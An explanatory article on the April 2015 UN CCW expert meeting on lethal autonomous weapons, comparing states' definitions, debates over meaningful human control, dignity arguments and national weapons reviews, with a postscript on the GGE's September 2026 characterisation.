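# The April 2015 Geneva meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons

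## The meeting and the weapons it was called to discuss

From 13 to 17 April 2015, diplomats and invited experts met at the United Nations in Geneva to discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which are roughly weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons. Ambassador Michael Biontino of Germany chaired the "informal meeting of experts", which had no power to make decisions. Governments used it to set out their positions, some of them for the first time, on what these weapons are, how much control people must keep over them and whether existing law is enough.

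### The CCW and the road to April 2015

The CCW entered into force in 1983. The main treaty contains general provisions, such as how a state joins, while five protocols contain the prohibitions and restrictions. Members, known as states parties, can negotiate further protocols as new weapons appear, according to UN Geneva's press release on the meeting, *States Parties to Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons Conclude Discussions* (2015). In 1995 they adopted a protocol against blinding lasers before any army had fielded one. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of NGOs that wants a similar advance ban on autonomous weapons, cited that precedent during the week of the meeting in *Second multilateral meeting opens* (2015). The treaty had 120 states parties in April 2015. They decide by consensus, so one government can block a new mandate or a new protocol.

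Autonomous weapons first came before governments as a human rights matter. On 30 May 2013 Christof Heyns, a South African jurist and the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, presented a report to the Human Rights Council calling for a moratorium on building them. Morley (2015), in *Debate on Autonomous Weapons Resumes*, credits that report with starting the international debate. Twenty states responded to Heyns in the Council, and Brazil, France, Pakistan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States asked that the CCW take up the subject. The states parties agreed to do so that November. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who coordinated the Campaign, recorded the decision in *Report on Activities* (2014).

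The first informal meeting ran from 13 to 16 May 2014 under a French chair, Ambassador Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel. Most delegations regarded LAWS as weapons that nobody had yet developed. In November 2014 the states parties agreed to meet again, for up to five days. The mandate, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), was to discuss "questions related to emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems" in light of the treaty's objectives and purposes. The chair would then submit a report, on his own responsibility, "objectively reflecting the discussions held". The mandate did not mention negotiation, and governments that wanted to keep their existing weapons out of the discussion soon made use of the words "emerging technologies".

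A few weeks before the meeting, Biontino circulated an annotated programme and a "food-for-thought" paper listing the issues. He also invited governments to submit papers, and Austria, Chile, Cuba, Japan and Pakistan did. Eight thematic sessions followed a general debate on the Monday morning. UNODA's *Réunion d'experts de 2015 sur les systèmes d'armes létales autonomes (SALA)* lists them: two on technical issues, two on the characteristics of LAWS, one on international humanitarian law (IHL, the law of armed conflict), two on "overarching issues" such as ethics, human rights and security, and a final one on transparency and the way ahead. Biontino enlisted ambassadors from Albania, Chile, Finland, Hungary, Sierra Leone, South Korea, Sri Lanka and Switzerland as "friends of the chair", and each led a session. Thirty invited speakers, ten of them women, opened the discussions. The 2014 meeting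 had heard 18 experts, all men.

Attendance counts differ slightly. Morley gives 88 countries, while Wareham (2015), in *Report on Activities*, gives 90, made up of 76 states parties, one state that had signed but not ratified, and 13 that had done neither. Wareham's figure is the better one to use because she breaks it down. Her report is also the fullest account of what delegates said from the floor. Wareham is a campaigner, but she compiled the report from posted statements and several people's notes, and she quotes opponents of a ban at length.

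### Three definitions and four weapons

Countries had not agreed on a definition of LAWS. Three descriptions used that week are very similar, but they differ in what a person must be doing for a weapon not to count as LAWS.

UN Geneva's press release described fully autonomous weapons as those that "could identify and attack a target without human supervision". Under this wording, a weapon is not fully autonomous if a person supervises it, even if that person only watches and is ready to stop it.

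Cuba, in a statement on ethics that Wareham quotes, described weapons that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention". This description covers weapons that need no human action between activation and attack, even if someone is watching.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed the most detailed wording. Its opening statement, *Autonomous weapon systems* (2015), defines an autonomous weapon as one with autonomy in its "critical functions", meaning that it can select and attack targets without human intervention. Selecting covers searching for or detecting, identifying and tracking a target, while attacking covers intercepting, using force against, neutralising, damaging or destroying it. The ICRC chose these functions because they bear most directly on the rules of IHL that require attackers to tell military targets from civilians,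 to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and to take precautions. It had used much the same definition at its own expert meeting in 2014, and it made explicit in a later statement that the critical functions do not include movement or navigation.

The list below sorts four weapons according to the wording of each definition, to show how far the definitions agree. No delegation drew up such a list in 2015.

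| Weapon | UN Geneva: no human supervision | Cuba: no further intervention once activated | ICRC: autonomy in selecting and attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Ship's defensive gun in automatic mode, with a sailor watching | Outside | Inside | Inside |
| Loitering anti-radar munition, with no operator after launch | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Learning system that picks human targets | Inside, unless someone supervises it | Inside | Inside |

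A drone's pilot may sit a continent away but still chooses the target and fires, so the drone is clearly not an autonomous weapon. Russia reminded the meeting that states had agreed in 2014 to leave drones out of these talks. Cuba and Iraq still raised them, Iraq because Islamic State forces had bought armed drones on the black market.

A ship's gun in automatic mode is harder to classify. Its radar picks up an incoming missile and the gun fires within seconds, too quickly for the crew to approve each shot. A sailor at a console still supervises the gun and can shut it down, so it falls outside the press release's wording. But it meets Cuba's and the ICRC's definitions, which require only that a weapon find and attack its target without anyone intervening.

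The loitering munition circles over an area until it detects a radar signal of a type stored in its memory, then dives on the source. All three definitions appear to cover it. But the word "select" leaves room for an objection, because the people who loaded the radar signatures and chose the search area arguably did the selecting, and the munition only carried out their choice. Israel's delegation argued similarly about LAWS in general, saying that they would not be "making decisions or exercising judgment by themselves", but would operate as people had designed and programmed them. The United States had also told the 2014 meeting that machines match what they sense against criteria that humans set.

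The ICRC's list of verbs addresses this by counting searching and detecting as part of selection. That is a choice of definition, but there is a good legal reason for it. A commander who launches the munition knows what type of radar it will strike, but may not know which radar, or whether it stands beside a barracks or a hospital. Without that knowledge, it is hard to weigh the harm to civilians.

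The learning system troubled delegates more than any other weapon. The press release's definition excludes it when a person is watching it, even if it selects people to kill. Cuba's and the ICRC's definitions cover it, but in the same way as the ship's gun. None of the three distinguishes weapons that attack people from those that attack missiles, or weapons whose behaviour changes as they learn from those that behave as they did in testing. Separately from its definition, the ICRC said that the ethical questions are most acute when the target is human.

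France had proposed a much narrower concept of autonomy in 2014. Its delegation said that autonomy implies a lack of human supervision, unpredictable actions and an ability to adapt to a changing environment. Of the four weapons, only the learning system would qualify, and only if it were unsupervised. If LAWS are defined in the French sense, a government can support strict limits on them without restricting any of its current weapons. Under the ICRC's wording, the same limits might apply to weapons already aboard its ships.

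### Did such weapons exist?

The British delegation argued that LAWS "do not exist and may never exist". It supported this with ten questions that military targeting staff work through when they validate a target. It said a robot able to answer them would need programming more complex than anything available in 2015 or envisaged for the future. The United Kingdom had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. It operated a limited number of defensive systems with an automatic mode, but a person always set the parameters.

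Neither Cuba's definition of an autonomous weapon nor the ICRC's requires the weapon to reproduce the judgement of a targeting team, and neither exempts a weapon because somebody set its parameters in advance. Few would dispute that no machine could reproduce that judgement in 2015, so the argument would hold if the definitions required it.

A speaker from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, contradicted the British view directly, saying "we already have weapons that can select targets without human intervention." The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was more guarded, writing that the armed forces of the United States, China, Israel, South Korea, Russia and the United Kingdom were using autonomous weapons "with various degrees of human control". The ICRC also spoke of existing autonomous weapons. It said armed forces ran many of them autonomously only in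 certain modes, for short periods and against limited types of target, and had an operator oversee most of them in real time.

Hardly anyone in Geneva disputed the facts about defensive guns, but participants disagreed about what to call the guns and were not always consistent. Cuba said that lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) did not yet exist, although its own definition covers a ship's gun in automatic mode. By Friday, Germany was listing the non-existence of LAWS among the points of common ground.

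The choice of words still had practical consequences. If autonomous weapons do not yet exist, every question about them is hypothetical and any rule can look premature. If they already exist, governments have experience to share and legal reviews to disclose, and others can ask what limits they place on such weapons and why. The ICRC wanted that discussion and warned that a focus on distant hypothetical weapons would displace it. Ian Anthony of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) also advised starting from the critical functions of present-day systems, and Finland thought this more useful than speculating about future technology.

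The American position was the most awkward. In the opening debate Meier (2015), in *U.S. Opening Statement at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts*, relied on the phrase "emerging technologies" in the mandate. The talks concerned future weapons, he said, and therefore not remotely piloted aircraft "or other existing weapons systems". Michael Meier, who led the delegation, also described Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons. It sets technical criteria and requires senior officials to approve proposals for autonomous weapons, and in his words it "neither encourages nor prohibits" their development. (The department issued a newer version in January 2023, which Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by AWS*, cites in a comparison of current definitions.)

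Three days later the U.S. Delegation (2015) called LAWS a kind of weapon "that does not currently exist". In the same statement it explained that, without higher-level approval, the directive permitted "human-supervised lethal autonomous weapons" only to defend occupied installations or vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The weapons could not select humans as targets, and a ship's gun in automatic mode fits this description almost exactly.

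The two passages are consistent if "LAWS" in Geneva meant weapons without supervision, while the directive also covers weapons with it. But the delegation never drew that distinction, and it used nearly the same name for both. Intentionally or not, this kept America's own defensive systems out of a discussion to which they were plainly relevant. The exception still shows that one major military power drew its line in practice by the purpose of the weapon and the nature of the target, neither of which is part of the ICRC's definition.

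### Did a definition have to come first?

Stuart Russell, a prominent artificial intelligence researcher and the first expert to speak, thought the problem of defining autonomy was overblown. He said the definition was "straight-forward" and should not hold up an agreement. In his view, one could examine a weapon's software or hardware and decide whether it allowed for meaningful human control. An inspector can establish whether a weapon is able to fire without an operator's command, but the rest of the week showed that there was disagreement over whether the control that remains is "meaningful".

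Others found the difficulty in the technology. Raja Chatila, a French roboticist, had told the 2014 meeting that autonomy was a "relative notion", and the United States had said there were "no clean dividing lines". In 2015 China wanted to know what the inherent feature of LAWS was, if not intelligence. Since nobody knew what these future systems would look like, it added, nobody could yet say whether they would be conventional weapons or weapons of mass destruction. That was a pointed remark in a forum whose remit is conventional weapons. India spoke of the "creeping nature of technology". Existing weapons acquire new functions one at a time, and no single upgrade obviously turns an old weapon into an autonomous one. (India went on to ask how states could review a weapon that they could not define.)

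Several governments concluded that a definition had to come first. South Korea wanted common understandings before any ban, and Russia thought it too early to discuss transparency while the subject was "not fully defined". Cuba also wanted a definition first, though it was among the firmest supporters of a ban, so the demand was not simply a delaying tactic, even if it could serve as one. According to SIPRI, France and the United States had argued in 2014 that it was premature to formulate a definition. In 2015 the U.S. delegation cited "significantly divergent views on the definition of LAWS" as a reason customary law could not be said to prohibit them. Each argument is defensible by itself, but together they leave very little room for a rule to develop.

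The ICRC suggested that states could "set some boundaries for the discussion" without "engaging in a definition exercise". The campaign group Stop Killer Robots later gave similar advice, saying that states should work with a rough characterisation and leave a full definition for treaty negotiations.

Whether this is precise enough depends on what the definition is for. A ban on a class of weapons needs a precise definition, because no navy will accept a ban without knowing whether it covers the navy's defensive guns. A duty to keep human control over every attack could apply to any weapon, so it needs a much less precise definition of the weapons, although states would then have to define control. A definition that sets the subject for discussion can be broad, provided everyone understands that a weapon is not unlawful just because the definition covers it. Much of the confusion in 2015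 came from delegates treating a description of the subject as a list of weapons to ban.

### The characterisation of September 2026

States eventually adopted the broader approach. On 4 September 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the formal CCW body that had by then taken over the subject, adopted a report by consensus (*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Paragraph 25 of the report characterises LAWS. According to a United Nations transcript of the final session, Nigeria's delegate summarised the core of this characterisation as the capacity to identify, select and engage targets without intervention by a human operating the system. This is close to what the ICRC had proposed in Geneva in 2015. The test does not include human supervision, on which the 2015 press release had relied.

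The Group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, put his understanding of the paragraph on record a few hours before its adoption. According to a machine-made United Nations transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" govern the whole characterisation. On his reading, a system's intended purpose and primary function do not matter; the Group had considered proposals in those terms and declined them. A navy therefore cannot exclude its gun from the category on the grounds that it is for defence.

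He also distinguished between attacks in which the people planning or carrying them out have themselves identified a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, and attacks in which they give the system a category and leave it to determine which objects to engage. Being given a category does not exclude a system from the characterisation. The GGE's working draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, had stated more directly that a weapon remains within the characterisation even when a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. On the chair's reading, a loitering munition is a lethal autonomous weapon if it is sent to hunt for any radar of a given type, but may not be if it is sent against one radar battery that its crew has already identified.

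The old claim that such weapons do not exist is hard to defend under a test of this kind. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) refers to growing reports of autonomous weapons on the battlefield, and The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that countries are already using weapons that can select targets and apply force without human input.

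In den Bosch called the text a "working characterization", and some governments took care that it was not treated as anything more. Before the adoption, which took place without a vote, Turkey stated for the record that it regarded paragraph 25 as descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings, and that it did not want the Group's work to become the basis for a legally binding instrument.

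## Meaningful human control and its critics

However states define LAWS, they still have to decide what people must do when using them. The most common answer in April 2015 was that people must keep "meaningful human control". According to Boulanin's *Mapping the Debate on LAWS at the CCW* (2016), the phrase was coined by Article 36, a British NGO that helped to found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and is named after the treaty article on legal reviews of new weapons. Heyns had used a similar phrase in 2013, when he told the Human Rights Council that people should "in one way or another retain meaningful control over weapons of war", according to the South China Morning Post's *UN urges freeze on robot weapons*.

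### Control over each attack

Richard Moyes, the organisation's managing partner, and the academic Heather Roff later reduced the idea to two premises in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016). The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts them, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have control in any substantive sense. The first premise rules out very little, since no government in Geneva defended weapons free of all control. The second demands much more, because it requires the person to understand what they are doing.

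The organisation wanted this control over every individual attack. Boillot (2014), in *Remarks on autonomous weapons systems at CCW, 13 Nov 2014*, had argued that existing law implies human control but does not explicitly require it. According to Article 36's *CCW experts meeting on autonomous weapons* (2015), the single attack matters because the rules of IHL address people, who have to apply them to each attack in its own circumstances. An attack may involve several uses of force, but it must have limits in time and space. If an army could call a month-long patrol over a whole province one attack, a single order would cover every strike that month, and the officer who gave it could not have weighed the danger to civilians near any of them.

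According to the organisation, users have less control when a weapon operates for longer or over a wider area, when it recognises targets by broader indicators (such as any warm engine instead of one type of radar), or when more people and objects in the surroundings match those indicators. An attack therefore has to be contained enough for a commander to gather and assess the information needed to judge its military usefulness, risk to civilians, legality and moral acceptability. The organisation gave no figures for duration or area, so its test is a matter of degree.

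Austria brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the official papers. It was the only one of the five governments that sent papers in advance to use the concept as its title, according to the list in Reaching Critical Will's *Working papers and other documents submitted to the 2015 CCW Meeting* (2015). On the Friday it asked for a formal working group to examine the concept thoroughly. Maya Brehm, a legal researcher at the Geneva Academy, brought it into the expert sessions. She had presented Article 36's approach at a lunchtime side event in May 2014, according to the organisation's *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW* (2015). A year later she was one of four speakers who opened the first official session on the characteristics of LAWS. Article 36 noted the next day that some of the four had thought the concept helpful for "normative guidance", meaning guidance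 on what people ought to do. ICRAC, a campaigning group of scholars, also distinguished a norm from something states could apply, and asked from the floor how states could get from one to the other.

### Two test cases

Two invented cases show what the requirement would change. In the first, a computer marks targets on a screen, and the weapon fires only if an operator approves. The operator has a few seconds for each target and no information except the mark. A person intervenes before every strike, so the weapon would not be autonomous under Cuba's definition or the ICRC's. It would still fail the organisation's test, because the operator does not know what they are approving.

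It also falls short of present-day practice as CNAS's *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015) describes it. The think tank found three components of meaningful control in existing weapons. Operators make informed, conscious decisions; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure the action is lawful; and designers have tested the weapon realistically, while the operators have had proper training. The operator at the screen lacks the first two, however well trained. CNAS took no position on whether states should adopt the concept.

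In the second case, a commander's scouts check a stretch of coast and find only an enemy radar battery. The commander releases a loitering munition there for twenty minutes, programmed to strike that type of radar. Nobody approves the strike itself. Yet the time is short, the area small, the indicator narrow and the surroundings nearly empty, so all four of the organisation's factors favour control. The time limit reduces the risk to civilians, but a fishing boat with a similar radar might still sail in before the twenty minutes are up.

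Article 36 was not entirely consistent about such cases. Its criteria seem to permit this one, but in the same intervention it asked whether anyone wanted systems that could release munitions "without a human being pulling the trigger or pressing the button", and it plainly expected the answer no. If a person has to trigger each strike, the commander does not meet the standard for meaningful human control.

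Germany, by contrast, refused to accept that an autonomous system alone should decide over life and death "without any possibility for a human intervention". The hurried operator meets this standard because they can withhold approval, but the commander meets it only if somebody can still call off the munition. Two governments could therefore both endorse human control and still disagree about both cases.

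### The moral case

The organisation's criteria are largely legal and practical, but the moral case for control is simpler: killing a person requires a human decision, which a machine cannot make, so people must keep control over killing.

Heyns gave the most direct support for the first premise. Acheson (2015), in *Rights and responsibilities of humanity*, reported his argument that even a person whom IHL allows an army to kill keeps a right to dignity. A commander may also decline a lawful attack for moral reasons, and an autonomous weapon would probably remove that option. Heyns thought the dignity of the people who deploy the weapon was also at stake. If a machine determines when, where and how to use force, it is doubtful whether they are still acting as moral agents.

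The Holy See's representative, Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, made a philosophical argument in an address published by Vatican Radio (2015). He cited the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, for whom meeting another person face to face is one of the experiences that awaken conscience and responsibility. Tomasi said that every war is a step back from human dignity, and that a war fought by machines on one side, with no people present, could make the dehumanisation worse.

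Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch defended the second premise in *Human Rights Implications of Fully Autonomous Weapons*. She argued that machines could neither comprehend nor respect the value of human life, and quoted Heyns's remark that "machines lack morality and mortality". Several of her examples came from policing, where human rights law allows lethal force only as a last resort. She argued that a robot could not calm a suspect by appealing to reason or emotion, and that a suspect is more likely to surrender to a human officer. A better machine might overcome some of these limits in ability, but the claim about respect does not depend on how well the machine performs.

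Tomasi gave both kinds of support. He said that applying a principle to a particular case requires what Aristotle and Aquinas called prudence, which is hard to translate into algorithms. He also said that the legal and ethical status of an act depends partly on the intention behind it, and that robotics in 2015 had nothing that readily corresponded to intention.

There was little need to contest this second premise, since Israel itself denied that LAWS would make decisions. The conclusion is harder to defend, because the argument does not establish when the human decision has to take place. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who spoke in the same session as Heyns and Docherty, suggested that moral reflection might take place while people design the weapon. In *The right to life and the Martens Clause*, Lin (2015) also questioned the first premise. Few soldiers consider the worth of an adversary each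 time they pull a trigger, and many act out of hatred or anger. Nor does anyone demand respect from a bullet or a war dog. Lin granted that a soldier could at least act for the right reasons, which a machine never can. But if a machine lacks the capacity for respect, he argued, it makes little sense to hold it to a standard based on that capacity.

Heyns's point about those who deploy the weapon partly answers this, because the duty of respect falls on the people who send the machine, and they do have the capacity. Lin himself gave an example of a state that had put dignity before security. In 2006 German courts struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner, partly because it treated the passengers as objects and as numbers. He thought critics could perhaps make a similar argument about LAWS, though the passengers were innocent and an enemy soldier is a lawful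 target.

The U.S. Delegation replied that any account of dignity had to consider that armed conflict inherently violates dignity, whatever the weapon. Acheson accepted this but insisted that violence by machine was particularly undignified. That restates the claim in dispute, and Lin had asked why a clean shot from a machine should be worse than a messy death at human hands. Still, the American reply shows only that LAWS would not be the first weapons to violate dignity, which leaves open whether they would violate it more than other weapons do.

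Canada asked about the dignity of the people whose lives such weapons could save. In 2014 Israel and the Czech Republic had argued that there might be a moral duty to use LAWS in some circumstances, since machines would not act from fear, fatigue or revenge. The United States suggested that LAWS might make governments readier to send peacekeepers. Heyns (2017) later answered that the rights to life and dignity rule out full autonomy in the use of force even where human rights considerations seem to favour it. This position is coherent, but people whom a more accurate weapon would have spared might not accept it. In 2015 the choice was hypothetical, and the United States said only that LAWS "may" continue the trend towards greater precision.

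The argument from dignity is also narrower than the organisation's requirement, which applies to every attack. The argument gives no reason to object when a ship's gun shoots down an unmanned missile.

### Was the phrase too vague?

France called the term meaningful human control "too vague" on both Monday and Tuesday. It preferred to talk about autonomy and suggested predictability as a way forward, though by Friday it supported further debate on the concept. India had been sceptical in 2014 and now said "our doubts have deepened". It did not think control could stand alone as an idea, and found the term's purpose and implications unclear. Pakistan said it was "equally confused". China recognised that the concept had support, but warned the meeting not to assume that silent states were in favour.

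Switzerland raised the most useful objection. It considered control an ethical issue, not a legal one, and said that words like "meaningful", "effective", "adequate" and "appropriate" have "no meaning by themselves". It recommended discussing control in relation to a clearly identified goal. The commander on the coast, for example, may well have enough control if the goal is compliance with IHL, but may not if the goal is respect for each person killed, because the commander never considers the individuals standing beside the radar.

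In *Prohibiting autonomous weapons systems* (2015), Elizabeth Minor of the organisation Article 36 dismissed such doubts as a stalling tactic. She saw the ambiguity as an opportunity for states to build a common concept, as they had done with "unacceptable harm" before the ban on cluster munitions. She was right that a vague phrase can start a negotiation, but her accusation of stalling is unfair to Pakistan, which wanted a ban more firmly than almost anyone, and to Switzerland, which proposed a way to make the phrase precise.

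### Judgement instead of control

For the United States, Meier told the opening debate that Directive 3000.09 aims to "ensure appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Two days later the delegation said it preferred this wording because "meaningful human control" could be ambiguous, or so narrow that it left out much of what people do. People exercise judgement when they develop, acquire and use a weapon, it said, and a commander has to consider many factors before employing it.

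Control suggests that a person can still affect what the weapon does, whereas judgement can take place once, before launch, after which nobody may be able to intervene. In practice the two standards may be closer than they sound, because the organisation's criteria do not require a way to recall the weapon either. The adjective is the weaker part of the American formula, since "appropriate" is no clearer than "meaningful", and Switzerland had named both. The Department of Defense nevertheless kept the phrase in the newer version of the directive.

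Israel took the idea further and thought it "safe to assume" that human judgement would enter at every phase, from research and programming through testing and approval to the decision to employ the weapon. This describes well how armies acquire weapons, but programmers and testers judge types of situation, often years ahead, and cannot know who will be standing near a particular target. Only the decision to employ the weapon comes close to the attack-by-attack judgement that the organisation had in mind. How much control that decision provides depends on the limits of time, area and target that come with it, and Israel did not specify any.

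The United Kingdom came closer to describing what judgement involves. Its delegation listed ten "target validation" questions, which it stressed were not exhaustive, as part of a process that staff repeat as they go. It called the whole process "fundamentally based upon human judgment". As a standard, the list would be more exact than either adjective, and an operator with a few seconds per target could hardly work through it. But the delegation did not propose it as a standard, and on Friday it said it was "not convinced" of the value of additional guidelines or legislation.

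Russia moved towards the idea of meaningful human control without adopting the phrase. Wareham noted that Russia for the first time affirmed the "unacceptability of losing control" of weapons. It also said that the human factor should increase as a weapon's autonomy increases. Taken literally, this principle is very strict, because military planners value autonomy partly for saving manpower. Russia also warned against criteria outside IHL, which it feared would admit political bias. It still had questions about the word "meaningful" and promised to do "serious homework" on it.

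### How many states were in favour?

Wareham reports that two-thirds of the 32 states that spoke in the opening debate, which would be 21 or 22, referred to the need for "meaningful or effective or adequate" human control. Wareham also says that 18 expressed interest in "meaningful human control" specifically, but a footnote names 19.

The first two figures are compatible, because the larger one includes states that used other adjectives. The extra name in the footnote is Greece, which is missing from Wareham's own list of the 32 speakers and from the list for that day in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts* (2015). Greece spoke on the Wednesday and again on the Friday, when it asked for more discussion of the concept, so Wareham probably added it from the later sessions. Boulanin names the same countries except Greece. So 18 of the 32 speakers, or 56 per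 cent, used the phrase itself.

However, the count measures interest rather than commitment, and it includes Switzerland despite that country's view of the adjectives. Boulanin also lists 18 states as welcoming the concept as a possible framework for discussion, but with Greece, Norway and Sierra Leone in place of Argentina, Brazil and Ecuador. Poland is on neither list, although it called the concept "a useful framework" for discussion. China's warning is numerically correct, since most of the treaty's states parties said nothing on the subject that Monday.

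### Is a duty of control the same as a ban?

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots said that meaningful human control "simply mirrors" its call for a ban. Wareham wrote that a ban would be a negative obligation and a duty of control would be a positive one, "but the result is the same."

That is true if states define the banned weapons by the absence of control. The Holy See did so. Tomasi wanted to prohibit lethal systems that escape effective human control, and said he was concerned less with autonomy than with lethal capacity combined with the possible loss of control. Article 36's *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016) likewise proposed defining LAWS as autonomous weapons "operating without the necessary forms of human control".

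But campaigners usually described the weapons much as Cuba did, by what they can do once activated, and under that description a ban and a duty of control give different results. The hurried operator breaches the duty with a weapon that the ban would not cover, and the commander on the coast may keep enough control over a weapon that the ban would cover. Heyns, too, treated control as a way of sorting weapons. Morley reported that Heyns welcomed "an emerging consensus" that control could distinguish acceptable forms of autonomous weapon from others.

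A ban on development and production also applies earlier than a duty of control over attacks, which binds a government when it uses the weapon. The same weapon may satisfy that duty in an empty desert and breach it in a town. The organisation Article 36 acknowledged this when it said that the requirement was likely to lead to prohibiting certain weapons "or certain uses of weapons".

Governments did not treat meaningful human control as equivalent to a ban. Of the 18 that used the phrase, Boulanin counts only Ecuador as a clear supporter of a ban. The Campaign's claim that the two were equivalent may even have reduced support for the concept. A government that wanted to keep its options open could accept a duty of control fairly easily, but had good reason to hesitate if the concept's sponsors said that accepting it amounted to a ban.

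### From "meaningful" to "context-appropriate"

The concept still had no agreed definition in August 2018, although both advocates and opponents of LAWS accepted that some human control was necessary, according to the ICRC's *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2018). By May 2025 the GGE was discussing "context-appropriate human judgement and control", the subject of a background paper by its chair. Human Rights Watch (2025) welcomed the paper's examination of what it called a "related concept" to meaningful human control. The newer phrase combines the American term "judgement" with the campaigners' term "control", and "context-appropriate" is closer to the American "appropriate" than to "meaningful". Two of the questions before states that spring concerned whether direct control was necessary, and the commander's case depends on the answer.

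In 2016 the organisation proposed defining LAWS by the lack of necessary control, but the GGE's characterisation of September 2026 did not follow that proposal. A weapon can therefore count as LAWS even if people keep it under control, and states have to decide separately how much control to require.

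## National weapons reviews and whether existing law is enough

In the opening debate, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States pointed to national weapons reviews as an existing way to assess autonomous weapons. In these reviews, a government's own experts check whether international law allows a new weapon before the government adopts it. The British delegation said this process had been "developed exactly for situations like the one we are now facing". A year later, the organisation Article 36 (2016) quoted the remark to reject it.

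### What the treaty requires

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to review new weapons and methods of warfare. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts one must determine whether its use would "in some or all circumstances" violate the protocol or any other international law that binds that state. The state need not publish the result or even reveal that it held a review. No international body checks these reviews, and states have never agreed on standards for them, although the ICRC issued guidance in 2006.

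The protocol binds only its parties, which do not include the United States, Israel, India or Pakistan. Switzerland told the meeting that the duty to review nevertheless applies to all states, a claim that needs a basis outside the treaty. According to the organisation Article 36, some participants that year thought reviews were arguably a customary obligation, meaning one that binds all states because they generally observe it and regard it as law. A practical argument for the duty is that every state has accepted some limits on weapons, and a government that never examines its weapons cannot know whether it is respecting them.

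The practical argument is the stronger one, because there was little practice to support a custom. In March 2016 Boulanin named ten states with review procedures: Australia, Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Russia, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. A month later the organisation Article 36 put the number known to have them at fewer than thirty. Boulanin was giving examples, so the two figures are compatible, but the CCW alone had 121 states parties at the time. American practice also adds little support for a custom, because the U.S. Delegation described its reviews as long-standing "policy", and a custom forms only when states act from a sense of legal duty.

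### A review in practice

American reviewers reject a weapon if its intended use is calculated to cause superfluous injury, if it is inherently indiscriminate, or if it belongs to a class that the law specifically prohibits.

The loitering anti-radar munition would probably pass all three tests. Superfluous injury means suffering beyond what the military purpose requires, and an ordinary explosive warhead causes the same wounds whether a person or a computer chose the target. A weapon is inherently indiscriminate if nobody can direct it at a military target or limit its effects. A munition that recognises one type of military radar can be used lawfully in an empty desert, so it does not fail this test merely because its use in a town might be unlawful. On the third test, no treaty prohibits autonomous weapons as a class. Autonomy alone therefore does not make a weapon fail any of the tests.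 The reviewers would then consider whether the munition needs legal restrictions, special training or its own rules of engagement.

The second test is much harder to apply to a system that learns and picks human targets. Someone reviewing a rifle can leave it to the soldier to tell fighters from civilians. Boulanin explains that if the weapon selects the targets, its reviewers also have to assess it against the rules on targeting. They need to know which objects its software confuses with targets, how it performs in crowded surroundings, and what it does after a malfunction or a cyber attack. Darren Ansell of the University of Central Lancashire told the meeting that failures could also come from missing software requirements, inadequate testing or unexpected use. Ireland asked whether a system might learn something that led to unintended consequences, in which case the weapon in the field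 would differ from the one the reviewers had tested.

Switzerland's answer was to test thoroughly and not to field any weapon that fails to behave predictably and lawfully. This is sensible but demanding, because a weapon that attacks no wrong object in 300 independent trials could still have a true error rate as high as 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. That limit holds only if the tr conditions resemble those in which the army will use the weapon. The review teams that the organisation Article 36 knew of were small and made up mostly of lawyers, who may lack the expertise to judge such evidence.

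Reviewers normally assess a weapon in its intended circumstances of use. The organisation Article 36 asked what would keep armed forces to those circumstances, for instance when a weapon is meant only for defence. The restrictions and rules of engagement in an American review are one answer. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch thought it "inconceivable" that armies would confine fully autonomous weapons to carefully prescribed roles. The Pentagon's directive already imposed limits of that kind, so this is too strong as a general claim. But senior officials could approve exceptions, and a government can change its own policy without anyone else's approval.

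### Does existing law make a ban unnecessary?

William Boothby of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy and Eric Talbot Jensen of Brigham Young University, two of the three experts who opened Wednesday's session on IHL, rejected both a ban and a moratorium. According to Wareham's summary, they argued that existing IHL can deal with LAWS and that states should concentrate on weapons reviews. On this view, IHL already covers every weapon, including new ones, and reviews identify those that cannot comply, so a ban is unnecessary.

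Hardly anyone disputed the premise that IHL covers every weapon. Russia observed that the duty to abide by IHL was the only element common to all the week's opinions, and Israel argued that "prudent employment" of LAWS might even promote compliance. China was more cautious, calling LAWS "an entirely new phenomenon" and warning that assuming the law automatically applied to them could legitimise them. The premise is sound, but Boothby and Jensen needed more than that, because law can apply to a weapon without settling how to judge it. The organisation Article 36 pointed out that no clear rule sets how much human control a lawful weapon needs, which leaves reviewers in different countries without a shared basis for deciding.

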